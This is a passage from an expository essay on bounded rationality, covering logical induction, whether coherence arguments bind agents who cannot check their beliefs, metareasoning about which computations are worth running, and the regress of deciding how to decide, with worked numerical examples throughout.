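Icard also reviews several later proposals. Barton Lipman (1991) used impossible worlds to put all of an agent's uncertainty into one enormous model, including its uncertainty about how to become less uncertain. The agent then maximises expected utility in that model, which seems to require even more of it than the original theory did. Haim Gaifman (2004) argued that mathematical inquiry should be treated like empirical inquiry. For example, someone who has run a probabilistic test on a large number may be 99% confident that it is prime, and can be at least as confident of whatever they deduce from that. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane (2012) complained that Good's changing probabilities are unprincipled and neglect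 evidence that the person already has. They preferred to measure how incoherent someone's credences are, and showed how a person can learn about mathematics by calculating without becoming more incoherent. Icard objects that this kind of work leaves out the cost of thinking almost entirely, so it gives no guidance on when to stop.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to assign credences to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It covers every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and treats a reasoner's credences as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. If the reasoner's credence in the sentence is 0.5 on a given day, anyone may buy shares from the reasoner, or sell shares to it, for 50 cents each.

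Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds proved theorems to a list, as a community of mathematicians might add to a database of checked proofs. *D*ₙ is the list on day *n*. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at each day's prices, and it counts as efficient if a computer can work out its trade for day *n* in a time that is at most some polynomial in *n*. (The choice of polynomial time is not crucial to the definition, according to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation.)

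Some sentences are never proved or refuted, so one can't wait to see whether a trader has made money. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value the trader's holdings in every world that the list has not yet ruled out. A world is any assignment of true and false to the sentences. To remain possible, it must make everything in *D*ₙ true and respect words such as "and" and "not", so that "A and B" is true exactly when both A and B are. It may contain contradictions that nobody has yet derived. A share in a false multiplication therefore counts as possibly worth $1 until the list contains enough to refute it.

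Let *T*ᵢ be the trader's trade on day *i*, and let *W* assign a dollar value to everything the trader holds, including cash. The trader exploits the prices if the set

$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ not ruled out by } D_n \Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader's possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the prices.

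Suppose a reasoner's credence in some sentence keeps falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, forever. A trader who buys one share whenever the price is low and sells it when the price is high makes at least 20 cents each time and never risks more than the price of one share. The criterion rules out this kind of exploitation, so the credence must eventually settle down. A trader who bought ten shares, then a hundred, then a thousand would not count as exploiting the prices, because its potential losses would have no limit.

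Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other results in this way. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner's credence that a late digit is 7 approaches 10%. The reasoner also learns patterns long before deduction confirms the individual cases. For example, if a program's outputs always fall in a certain range, the reasoner learns this without running the program on every input. In the limit, the credences obey the ordinary laws of probability.

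There is also an algorithm that meets the criterion. For any one trader, one can find prices at which that trader makes almost nothing. The algorithm combines the efficient traders into one large trader, adding more each day and giving the later ones less weight, then sets prices at which the large trader makes almost nothing.

This comes close to what the agent at the fork needed. The credences can be reasonable before the calculation is finished, and deduction gradually rules out the impossible worlds. But changing a reasoner's credences on any finite number of days does not affect whether it meets the criterion, so the criterion does not constrain what someone believes about 82,717 ten seconds from now, or next year.

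There is also no general way to compute how long to wait. Suppose a computable formula gave, for every provable sentence and every level below 1, a day after which the reasoner's credence stays above that level. One could then test whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching the credence. If a proof exists, the search eventually finds it. If none exists, the credence settles below 1, so it will eventually be below some level on a day when the formula requires a provable sentence to be above it. This test would decide provability for every sentence. No computer program can do that for a theory as strong as arithmetic, so no such formula exists.

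Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is inefficient and impractical, and that it does not decide what to think about. It sets prices day after day, with more computing power each day, without evaluating whether another day's thinking is worth the resources it uses. It could give the agent at the fork a credence of 0.5 in each column, but it would not determine whether the agent should calculate.

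### Do arguments for coherence apply to agents who can't check it?

The usual arguments for expected utility try to show that an agent who departs from it does badly by its own standards. A money pump exploits cyclic preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and ends up with what they started with and less money. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss. An agent whose credence that 181 × 457 = 82,717 is 0.5 will sell for 50p a ticket that pays £1 if the equation is true. Since it is true, the agent loses 50p whatever the world is like.

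Such arguments seem to apply to everyone, since the agent loses the 50p whether or not it could have foreseen the loss. Savage advised readers of his 1954 book to ask how they would react if they noticed themselves violating the theory's principles. Most people who discovered that they had paid three times to get back where they started would want to change something, which is some evidence that they accept coherence as a standard even though they often fall short of it.

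However, a sure loss is supposed to be a sign of irrationality because the agent could have foreseen it just by thinking, and an agent who can't do the thinking in time couldn't have. Losing to a bookmaker who has done the multiplication is a lot like losing to one who already knows who won the race, and it isn't irrational to know less than a bookmaker. Looking for every inconsistency in one's beliefs would also be a poor way to protect 50p, if checking even 140 beliefs could take a supercomputer billions of years. Icard mentions that Hacking's paper is also known for challenging Dutch book arguments.

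Representation theorems derive probabilities and utilities from preferences that meet certain conditions, so they give an agent whose preferences don't meet those conditions no probabilities or utilities to use. Savage's version also can't represent the relevant mistake, because it defines an act as an assignment of outcomes to states. A ticket that pays £100 if 181 × 457 = 82,717 pays £100 in every state, so it is the same act as receiving £100 for certain, and an agent can't prefer one to the other. Adding impossible worlds makes them different acts, but an agent can then be perfectly coherent about the enlarged set of worlds and still lose money to anyone who can multiply.

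As a compromise, Garrabrant and colleagues propose a criterion that they describe as a weakened ban on Dutch books. It protects a reasoner only against strategies that an efficient algorithm could carry out. It seems fair to ask a bounded agent to withstand bounded opponents. However, the criterion forbids only unlimited losses, so a reasoner who loses a million dollars and then learns better still meets it. The criterion therefore offers little protection to an agent with less money than that.

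The arguments seem to keep most of their force when the agent could find the fault with little effort. Anyone can spot a circle in their preferences among three holiday offers in a minute, and they then have a good reason to break it. When a fault is well hidden, the arguments still show that the agent would do better with different preferences or credences, but not that it should look for the fault. If an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its preferences contain a circle that would cost it £50, looking for the circle is worth at most 50p. The agent has to estimate that figure before checking, and may well get it wrong.

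## Treating each computation as a choice with a price

An agent can treat any piece of thinking, such as checking its preferences for hidden cycles, as an act with a cost. It lists computations alongside the actions it could take in the world and picks the option with the highest expected utility after subtracting costs. Computer scientists call this metareasoning, which means reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop.

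*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to James Matheson, who proposed it in 1968, drawing on Ronald Howard's theory of the value of information. That same year, I. J. Good independently suggested using it to control search in chess. He later used the phrase "Type II rationality" for agents that optimally decide what to compute before they act.

### What one computation is worth

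Suppose an agent must choose between A, which is worth 10, and B, which it estimates at 9. It can run a computation to find B's true value, which it thinks is equally likely to be 6 or 12. If the value is 6, the agent takes A, as it would have done anyway. If the value is 12, it takes B and gains 2. The computation is therefore worth ½ × (12 − 10) = 1 before subtracting its cost. If it costs 0.3, the agent gains 0.7 on average.

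The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final choice that it brings. (Some authors subtract the cost before they use the name.) The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made it the basis of a game-playing program. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treat each step of a search as a decision in the same sense as a move on the board. Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990) has their formula for a computation about any option other than the current favourite:

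$$E(\Delta) = \int_{\alpha}^{\infty} p(x)\,(x-\alpha)\,dx$$

Here α is the value of the favourite, and *p*(*x*) is the probability density of the other option's new value *x*. The integral starts at α because any lower result leaves the choice as it was. A computation about the favourite pays off when the favourite drops below the runner-up. If the agent could find out whether A is really worth 7 or 13, for example, that would be worth ½ × (9 − 7), which is also 1. One formula covers both cases:

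$$\text{Value of computation} = E\big[\max_i \mu_i'\big] - \max_i \mu_i$$

The agent's current estimate for option *i* is μᵢ, and its estimate after the computation is μᵢ′. The value of the computation about B is 11 − 10 = 1. At each step, the agent subtracts each available computation's cost from its value and carries out the computation with the highest result, provided that result is positive. When no result is positive, it stops computing and takes the option with the highest estimate.

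A very informative computation is worth nothing if it can't change the agent's choice. If the agent estimates B at 6 and a computation will show it to be 3 or 9, the agent learns as much about B as before, but takes A either way. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) gives the exact conditions under which the most informative computation is also the one that most improves the choice. Difficulty alone also doesn't determine whether to continue, because equally hard problems can justify carrying on or giving up, depending on how much the agent is likely to gain from more work (*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, 2026).

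Like the agent at the fork, this one may be unsure about arithmetic, so the calculation assumes that it is not logically omniscient. The calculation also assumes that the cost of thinking can be subtracted from the utility of the outcome. Horvitz and colleagues, in *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (1989), subtract it only when the two are separable and additive. That condition fails for a driver approaching a junction, who loses nothing by thinking until the car passes the turning and the preferred option is no longer available. Many models avoid this problem by assuming that the world does not change while the agent thinks. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) makes that assumption and lists relaxing it as future work.

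Russell tested the method on the board game Othello against a standard program that searched a fixed number of moves ahead. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way. When the opponent searched six moves ahead, Russell's program won six games to two while examining about one position for every 60 the opponent examined. Eight games is a small sample, and counting positions leaves out the time spent deciding which ones to examine. Russell admits that the full expression for Othello is not easy to evaluate during play, so the program relied on approximations and on tables prepared beforehand.

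### Two computations that are worthless separately

Now suppose the agent estimates B at 7, with A still at 10, and can run two computations. Each moves the estimate for B up or down by 2, with equal probability and independently of the other. Either one alone can raise B to 9 at most, so neither can change the choice, and the formula gives each a value of zero. An agent that judges them one at a time therefore takes A without running either. But a quarter of the time both would raise the estimate, bringing B to 11, so the pair is worth ¼ × (11 − 10) = 0.25.

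Running both computations costs 0.30, at 0.15 each, which is more than the 0.25 they gain. But the agent can run one first and run the other only if the estimate of B goes up, because if it falls to 5, the second computation cannot raise it above 10. This plan also gains 0.25 but costs only 0.15 + ½ × 0.15 = 0.225 on average, so it is worth following.

Russell and Wefald's Othello formula values each computation as if it were the last. They show that this "single-step assumption" is untenable in general, though the program that used it still won. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends a computation, the best plan also starts with a computation, so the rule never has an agent think when it should act. It may have the agent act when it should still be thinking, and Hay and colleagues say the rule often stops computation far too early.

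### Planning a whole course of thought

The remedy is to evaluate entire plans. Hay and colleagues describe the agent's situation by the results *s* that it has obtained so far. In each situation the agent can stop and collect its highest current estimate, or pay *c* for another computation *E*, whose result *e* leads to a new situation. The value of being in situation *s* is then

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{\max_i \mu_i(s),\; \max_E \Big[-c + \sum_e P(e \mid s)\,V(s,e)\Big]\Big\}$$

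We can solve this by working backwards. In the example with *c* = 0.15, if B has risen to 9, stopping is worth 10 and continuing is worth −0.15 + ½ × 11 + ½ × 10 = 10.35. If B has fallen to 5, the best choice is to stop, which is worth 10. The first computation is therefore worth −0.15 + ½ × 10.35 + ½ × 10 = 10.025, slightly more than the 10 from acting at once. Callaway and colleagues, in *Learning to select computations* (2017), define the value of a computation in this way, as the agent's gain from continuing optimally afterwards, minus the cost of all the computations it goes on to do.

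Even under the best plan, an agent can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Hay and colleagues give an example in which option A succeeds half the time and option B succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, which the agent thinks equally likely. The agent can simulate B as often as it likes. If a success is worth 1 and each simulation costs 0.005, the best plan is to continue until the numbers of simulated successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average and raises the expected utility from 0.5 to 0.532 after costs. However, there is no limit on how many simulations it may take, so the total cost can exceed what the decision is worth.

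But the score can keep returning to level. If it starts level, it is level again two simulations later with probability 4/9 (Hay and colleagues mistakenly give one third). About one time in 650, the agent is still undecided after sixteen simulations. By the eighteenth it has spent 0.09, more than the 0.083 that knowing B's true success rate from the start would have been worth. It is still right to go on, because the money already spent can't be recovered and the next simulations are as useful as they were at the beginning. Hay and colleagues prove that the expected spending under the best plan never exceeds the value of perfect information, although the spending in a single run can.

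They also show that how computations rank against each other depends on the other options available. Suppose that one option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, another is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out either option's value reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. A third option has a known value. If that value is 0, the agent should examine the riskier option first, for an expected payoff of 1.05 rather than 1.01. If it is 1, the agent should examine the safer option first, for an expected payoff of 1.20 rather than 1.14. So an agent can't decide what to think about by scoring each computation separately, even when each concerns a different option.

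Planning which computations to run is manageable in the simplest problems. Suppose one option has a known value, the other has an unknown success rate that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each simulation lowers the agent's utility by 0.005. The best plan then never runs more than 47 simulations, and it can be computed from a table of fewer than 1,200 entries. But with 20 different computations that each have two possible results, each computation has either not been run or has given one of its two results. That makes 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, situations to plan for just to choose which computation to run first.

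### Choosing a machine and paying for its running

Instead of pricing single computations, one can price whole methods. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, have the agent choose a Turing machine, which is the standard mathematical model of a computer program. The machine receives the agent's initial information *t*, runs, and outputs an act. In state *s* of the world, machine *M* has output *O*(*M*, *s*, *t*) and complexity *C*(*M*, *s*, *t*). Complexity may mean running time, memory, the size of the program or even how hard the program is to think of. The expected utility of choosing *M* is

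$$\sum_{s,\,t} P(s,t)\; u\big(s,\,t,\,O(M,s,t),\,C(M,s,t)\big)$$

The complexity appears inside the utility function, so the model doesn't require that costs simply subtract. It could handle the driver at the junction.

Their main example is a person who is asked whether a number below 2⁴⁰ is prime. A right answer is worth 10 and "pass" is worth 1. Using a machine that takes more than 2²⁰ steps subtracts 10 from the payoff, and using a faster one subtracts nothing. In an informal version with dollar payoffs, a wrong answer loses as much as a right one wins, so take a wrong answer here to be worth −10. Suppose the person believes that an exact test has a two-thirds chance of finishing within 2²⁰ steps, and that a quick test always finishes within that limit and is right nine times out of ten.

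| Machine | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Pass without looking at the number | 1 |
| Run the exact test to the end | 6.7 |
| Run the exact test, but pass if time runs out | 7 |
| Run the quick test | 8 |

The quick test is the best of these, and would be as long as it was right more than 85% of the time. (This assumes that whoever sets the question picks primes and other numbers about equally often. If all numbers below 2⁴⁰ were equally likely, only about one in 27 would be prime, and a machine that always answered "not prime" would be worth about 9.3.)

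Halpern and colleagues notice a difficulty like the one in Schwarz's argument at the fork. If the person chooses the machine after seeing the number, the best machine is one that just prints the right answer and halts. They solve this by letting the states of the world include impossible ones, in which a composite number is prime or a machine halts sooner than it really does. The person's probabilities over these states represent doubt about what each machine will output and how long it will take. Schwarz's objection that a coherent agent would have no such doubts applies to this step.

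In return, the model accounts for some things the standard theory can't express. Suppose that a safe contains a secret worth a million dollars and has a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits tells you nothing about the secret, so by the usual definition the information is worthless. But it cuts the time needed to try every possible combination, at one per second, from about 35,000 years to twelve days. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), Halpern and Pass use their model to give such information a positive value.

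They also use it to explain biases. In one example, a person has to guess a hidden bit, 0 or 1, from a series of signals and loses a little utility for each signal read. After enough signals, reading another isn't worth the loss, so the person ignores all later evidence. Two people who start with slightly different opinions and receive the same evidence may therefore reach opposite conclusions, because one of them stops reading early.

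Deciding whether to read each signal separately has the same flaw as judging computations one at a time. If each signal is right 70% of the time, a person who has read one signal guesses correctly with probability 0.7. A second signal alone doesn't help, because at most it produces a tie. Reading two more signals after the first raises the probability to 0.784. The person can skip the third if the second agrees with the first, so planning to read up to two more is worthwhile if each costs less than about 0.059.

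### How hard it is to choose what to think about

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), asked how much computation an agent needs to plan its computations. They studied three problems that most metareasoning systems must solve in some form. In each, the agent has a fixed time limit rather than a penalty for each step.

**Dividing time among several tasks.** A newspaper delivers in three cities and has until 5 a.m. to improve its truck routes. The company knows exactly how much it will save in each city for any number of hours its computer spends on that city's routes. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours it can save 4, but only by spending all six on the third city, so it can't just add an hour to the five-hour schedule.

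Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-complete, so most computer scientists would expect that no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof shows that the company's problem includes the "knapsack" problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. The company's problem becomes easy if each extra hour on a city saves less than the hour before. Judging one step at a time then works, because the company can give each hour to whichever city gains most from it. Conitzer and Sandholm think this pattern is unusual, since algorithms often have a set-up phase during which nothing improves.

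**Deciding which options to examine.** A robot can dig for gold at one site, silver at another or copper at a third, or not dig. Finding gold is worth 5, silver 3 and copper 2. Digging and finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1. The chance of gold is one in eight, and the chances of silver and copper are one half each. The robot has five units of time for tests. The silver test takes three units, and the gold and copper tests take two each.

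The best plan is to test for silver first. If there is silver, the robot should test for gold, because a copper test could no longer change its decision. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. This plan is worth about 2.28, compared with 1.5 for digging at the silver site without any tests. In general, even deciding which option to examine first is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. This holds even when the agent can examine each option only once and the only possible values are −1, 0 and 1.

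The best test to run first can depend on how many tests an agent has time for. For example, a robot comes to a gap that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It can climb down a staircase or jump over a hole, but a wrong guess destroys it, so it should walk away unless it is certain. It can check whether it is indoors, drop something and listen for it to land, or see whether it can walk round the gap. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors. If it has time for two, it should drop something first and use the result to choose the second test. Starting with the indoor check would then lower its expected utility from 5/12 to 4/12.

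This problem is NP-hard even when each situation allows only one answer to each test. When the answers can vary by chance, it is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Those problems include all of NP and probably many more. Conitzer and Sandholm consider this their most significant result.

These are worst-case results, and the two authors say they don't intend them as an argument against metareasoning. Many practical cases may be easy, and approximations may do well. But an agent that wants the best plan for its thinking can't count on finding it in less time than the thinking itself would take. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) describes this difficulty even for a class of planning problems that can be solved in polynomial time. The metareasoning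 problem can also be solved in polynomial time, but one way to set it up may involve solving the original problem, which they say defeats the purpose.

### When the environment is unknown

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows the probabilities of the possible results. Most earlier models of human planning also assume that the agent knows how its surroundings respond to its actions and only has to work out what to do. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (Godara and Alemán, 2024) drops this assumption. Its agent plays slot machines without knowing their chances of paying out. In each round, the agent can pull a lever or first think one step further ahead, at a cost, about what pulling a lever might teach it.

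Suppose five rounds remain. One machine has paid out 1 on two of three tries, so the agent estimates its chance of paying out at 0.6. The other is untried, with an estimate of 0.5. An agent that doesn't think ahead values the machines at 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so it chooses the familiar one. An agent that thinks one pull ahead considers that a success on the untried machine would raise its estimate to two thirds, and that after a failure it could go back to the familiar machine. Trying the new machine is then worth 0.5 + 4 × (½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.6) = 3.03. Thinking ahead changes the choice but raises the expected payout by only 0.03, so if it costs more than that, the agent should skip it and stay with the familiar machine.

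To find the best policy for thinking, Godara and Alemán have to track both the agent's beliefs about the machines and every way it might have thought part of the problem through. The number of these partial plans grows rapidly with the number of rounds and machines. They prove two theorems that reduce the number to consider. The best policy never includes thinking that leaves the next pull unchanged, and more thinking never lowers the agent's estimate of a machine's value. The agent can therefore stop thinking once its estimate for its favourite machine is at least as high as the estimate any other machine could reach after complete planning.

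Even then their solutions are approximate. They usually allow one step of thinking per round, and report that allowing several made no difference. In simulations, agents with a higher cost of thinking try uncertain machines less and repeat their choices more. People do the same in experiments when they are under time pressure or have something else to remember. This is decent evidence that the model captures something about people, but weaker evidence that people could use it. The model requires knowing what a machine could turn out to be worth after complete planning, and finding that out takes the complete planning that the gambler was trying to avoid, though researchers can do it. Godara and Alemán acknowledge that work of this kind describes the best policy and leaves aside how anyone arrives at it, whether through evolution, development or their own efforts.

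An unknown environment also makes it harder to tell when more thinking will help. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, finds that a more uncertain agent gains more from extra computation in some situations and less in others, so thinking more when unsure can be the wrong policy. The overall relation between uncertainty and benefit depends on the mix of these situations. It can reverse from one environment to the next, and even within the same environment with a different model. A rule for when to think that an agent learned in one environment may therefore mislead it in another.

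The agent's list of possibilities may also omit the truth, as when nobody considered the gardener's open gate in the maze. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) treats enlarging the list as another action that uses computing resources. The benefit is spread over all the remaining rounds, so enlarging the list may be worth the same resources early on but not near the end. This extends the method to a kind of thinking that the earlier formulas left out, although the agent still needs to estimate how much it would gain from hypotheses it doesn't yet have.

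Instead of planning how much to think, an agent can learn it from experience. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) lets agents that play Atari video games choose how much to compute, penalizes them for computing, and has them learn from actions and rewards alone. The agents learned to use their computation more efficiently, but they had many games to learn from, unlike someone who faces an unfamiliar decision once.

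### Does subtracting the cost solve anything?

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, object that charging for computation does not make the agent's problem any simpler. Let *U*(π) be the utility of a policy π and *C*(π) the cost of evaluating it. An agent that couldn't manage to maximise *U* now has the task

$$\max_{\pi}\,\{\,U(\pi) - C(\pi)\,\} \;=\; \max_{\pi}\, U'(\pi), \qquad \text{where } U' = U - C$$

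This is another expected utility problem with different numbers. Solving it has a cost that *C* leaves out. Including that cost produces a further problem, and so on without end. Ortega and colleagues add that each new problem is typically harder than the last.

One of their examples is choosing the longest straw from a huge, disordered heap. If each straw takes a second to measure, the straw with the greatest length minus measuring cost is the longest straw, and finding it still means measuring them all. Attaching the cost to the straw is a little odd, since an agent might pick up the longest one by luck in the first second. Halpern and colleagues more sensibly attach it to the search method. But the agent must then find the best method, and there are at least as many methods as straws.

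Defenders of the approach start from the same equation and welcome it. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) says that a bounded agent should aim for the best solution to an "augmented" problem, made up of some computations followed by an act. Because computations are acts with uncertain results, decision theory applies to them as it does to other acts. On this view, the paradox Savage suspected does not arise.

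The two sides mean different things by universality. Hüllermeier and colleagues mean scope, that the same standard applies to every agent and every choice. A problem that includes the cost of thinking supports this claim if it is still an expected utility problem, however hard it is to solve. Ortega and colleagues mean guidance, that an agent can use the theory to choose. They consider the equation a failure because solving it takes more time from an agent that already had too little. Neither argument addresses the remaining claim, that the theory always determines which act is right, since writing "max" in front of an expression does not guarantee that it has a maximum.

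The complexity results support Ortega and colleagues about guidance, at least for an agent that insists on the best plan. Halpern and Pass's *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) also supports them by pointing out that an agent may have to use resources to compute its probabilities, and that until it has them, it is unclear what an optimal decision would be. But the case against guidance is weaker when the agent settles for an approximation. Russell's Othello program used a formula that he and Wefald knew to be wrong in general instead of solving its metareasoning problem, yet it examined only a sixtieth of the positions. Icard's scientist also gained by checking, before starting a calculation, whether it would finish. Ortega and colleagues accept that agents may use metareasoning, and reject it only as a formal solution.

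Their own solution is to suppose that something interrupts the agent at a moment it can't foresee. It works on the original problem, keeps its best answer so far, and acts on that answer when time runs out. To an onlooker the agent seems to have weighed utility against the cost of thinking, though it never did. For the heap of straws, the agent draws at random until it finds one that is good enough. The search costs

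$$C = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\log E[N]$$

where *E*[*N*] is the average number of draws and α sets the exchange rate between information and utility. To find a straw in the longest 1% takes 100 draws on average, and to find one in the longest 0.01% takes 10,000. On this measure, the longer search costs only twice as much. That may suit an agent that can inspect many straws at once, but someone who picks them up one by one will spend a hundred times as long.

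The resulting theory also has the agent maximise expected utility minus an information cost. Ortega and colleagues can reply that the agent only has to draw random samples, and that the formula describes the result. But they also observe that one can construct, for any policy, an objective that the policy maximises. This is a problem for them and a bigger one for the claim about scope. If the theorist may choose the cost of thinking freely, every choice maximises expected utility after costs, so no choice counts as irrational by that standard.

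The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser observed that older Harvard professors, who already had a health plan, switched to a new one much less often than new professors chose it. Halpern and Pass explain this by the effort of analysing the plans, which someone content with their present plan may reasonably avoid. People sometimes become even more likely to keep what they have when there are more alternatives. Halpern and Pass can explain that too, if they assume a set-up cost that rises with the number of alternatives. Such a cost may exist, but it should be measured, for example by timing professors as they compare plans, before we accept that they chose well.

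## The regress of deciding how to decide

Ortega and colleagues complained that adding the cost of computation to a decision problem only replaces it with another problem that has its own cost. Economists have known for decades about this regress problem, in which choosing how to decide is itself a decision that the agent must make in some way. Conlisk gave it a notation in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996). P is the original decision problem, in which thinking costs nothing, and F is the operation that adds the cost of solving a problem to that problem. F(P) includes the cost of solving P but not the cost of solving F(P). Adding that cost gives F(F(P)), or F²(P), which leaves out the cost of solving F²(P), so the sequence P, F(P), F²(P), … never ends.

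Suppose a baker must decide how many loaves to bake. Baking last week's number takes no thought, but the baker will lose £64 if demand has changed a lot and £4 if it has changed a little. Each half-hour of calculation costs £5 and, on average, cuts the loss from baking the wrong number to a quarter of what it was. The baker decides in advance how long to calculate. The table gives the total expected loss in pounds, including the cost of calculating.

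| Time spent calculating | Demand has changed a lot (0.5) | Demand has changed a little (0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 4 | 34 |
| Half an hour | 21 | 6 | 13.50 |
| One hour | 14 | 10.25 | 12.13 |
| An hour and a half | 16 | 15.06 | 15.53 |

In P, the baker only chooses the number of loaves. In F(P), the baker also chooses how long to calculate, and an hour is best if the two kinds of change are equally likely. The baker may still bake the wrong number after that hour. The economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt called such a decision "optimally imperfect". Last week's receipts would show how much demand has changed. A baker who knew this would calculate for an hour or not at all, depending on the change, and lose only £9 on average. Looking at the receipts first is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about £3.12. The choice of whether to look belongs to F²(P).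 In F³(P), the baker could spend time estimating how much the receipts are likely to save, and so on.

Conlisk advises economists to ignore everything after F(P), at least at first, because F²(P) seems "overly convoluted". A baker who took this advice would never look at the receipts, even if looking cost £1 and left a saving of £2. Weatherson (2024) similarly objects in *Ties* that a problem can be convoluted to state and still have serious consequences.

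### Three separate complaints

According to Weatherson, economists have drawn opposite conclusions from the regress. Until about the time of Conlisk's article, they usually mentioned it as a reason to leave the cost of thinking out of their models. Later writers have mostly accepted that the cost is real and concluded that theories of optimal choice can't deal with it, so only experiments can show how people deal with it. Both groups tend to spend only a sentence or two dismissing theories of optimal choice that include the cost, so it is hard to tell which of three things they think the regress proves.

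No problem in the sequence is complete, because each leaves out the cost of solving it. The baker therefore never has a full list of options and costs. The economist Sidney Winter suspected in 1975 that an optimisation covering its own costs might involve the logical difficulties of self-reference.

A higher-level problem in the regress may have no solution. Even a complete list of strategies may not include a best one, since each might be slightly worse than another.

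Conlisk asks why someone who can't find the best choice in P should be able to find it in F(P), which will often be more complicated. He considers the reply that people learn the right amount of thought by repetition. A baker who bakes every week might gradually settle on an hour of thought without working out that an hour is best. But this works only under conditions that Conlisk thinks are delicate: the problem must stay hard enough for the cost of thinking to matter, the same amount of thought must be right every week, and the baker must in fact settle on it.

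### A problem that contains every level

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) answers the complaint that no complete problem exists. In its example, an agent can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent is unsure whether the number is prime, so it has more options, such as testing the number on a computer. It is unsure about those options too, since the test may take too long, so it has still more, such as buying a book of algorithms.

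Lipman builds up the agent's problem by alternately listing what the agent can do and what it is unsure about. Let *D*₀ be the set of acts and *S*₀ the set of possibilities the agent considers, including impossible ones, such as a number being prime when it isn't. *D*₁ adds every procedure that uses computations about *S*₀ to choose an act. The agent's uncertainty about those procedures enlarges *S*₀ to *S*₁, *D*₂ adds the procedures that use computations about *S*₁, and so on. The problem is complete if the list of options includes every procedure for resolving the agent's uncertainty about those options.

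One might expect to get a complete list by combining *D*₀, *D*₁, *D*₂ and all the other finite levels. In general this fails. Consider a procedure that runs a computation from the first level, then one from the second, then one from the third, and so on. The agent could follow it, but no finite level contains it, so the combined list doesn't either. Adding it creates new uncertainty and therefore new procedures. Lipman continues the construction through infinite levels, which mathematicians number with "transfinite" ordinals, and proves that there is a level α at which nothing new appears:

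$$D_\alpha = D(S_\alpha)$$

Here *D*(*S*) is the set of all procedures that use computations about *S*.

The proof requires a limit on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can draw on, though this limit may be a very large infinite number. Without this limit, there would be at least as many procedures as sets of possibilities. Since any set has more subsets than members, the possibilities could never cover the uncertainty about all the procedures. Lipman also assumes that adding options doesn't change how the agent sees the options it already had.

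The finite levels are enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many aspects, and if there is a fixed, finite limit on how many steps any procedure can run. Any real machine with a deadline seems to meet these conditions. Lipman prefers not to rely on the step limit, because without a deadline there is typically time for one more computation.

The theorem shows that the regress does not rule out a complete problem, but it does not answer the other two complaints. Lipman completes his model by assuming that the agent chooses whichever option it perceives as best. He puts almost no conditions on those perceptions, so nothing guarantees that one of infinitely many procedures will seem best.

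A bounded agent also can't use the theorem to choose. The proof doesn't show how to construct the complete problem, and in any case the economist is supposed to construct it, not the agent. Lipman takes the agent's perceptions as given, however mistaken they are. Someone who is certain that every large odd number is prime will take the $100 without deliberating if the number is odd, and in this model that choice is optimal.

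### When the levels agree

Even without a complete problem, an agent could stop if it reached a level after which thinking about how to think changed nothing. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, uses this idea to distinguish harmless regresses from vicious ones. He calls a regress of decisions harmless if every level recommends the same decision from some point on. Gilbert Ryle had argued in 1949 that intelligent action cannot always require intelligent planning beforehand, because the planning would require planning too, and so on. Mongin replies that an infinite sequence is not absurd in itself. Game theorists, for example, assume that players know the rules, know that the other players know them, and so on without end.

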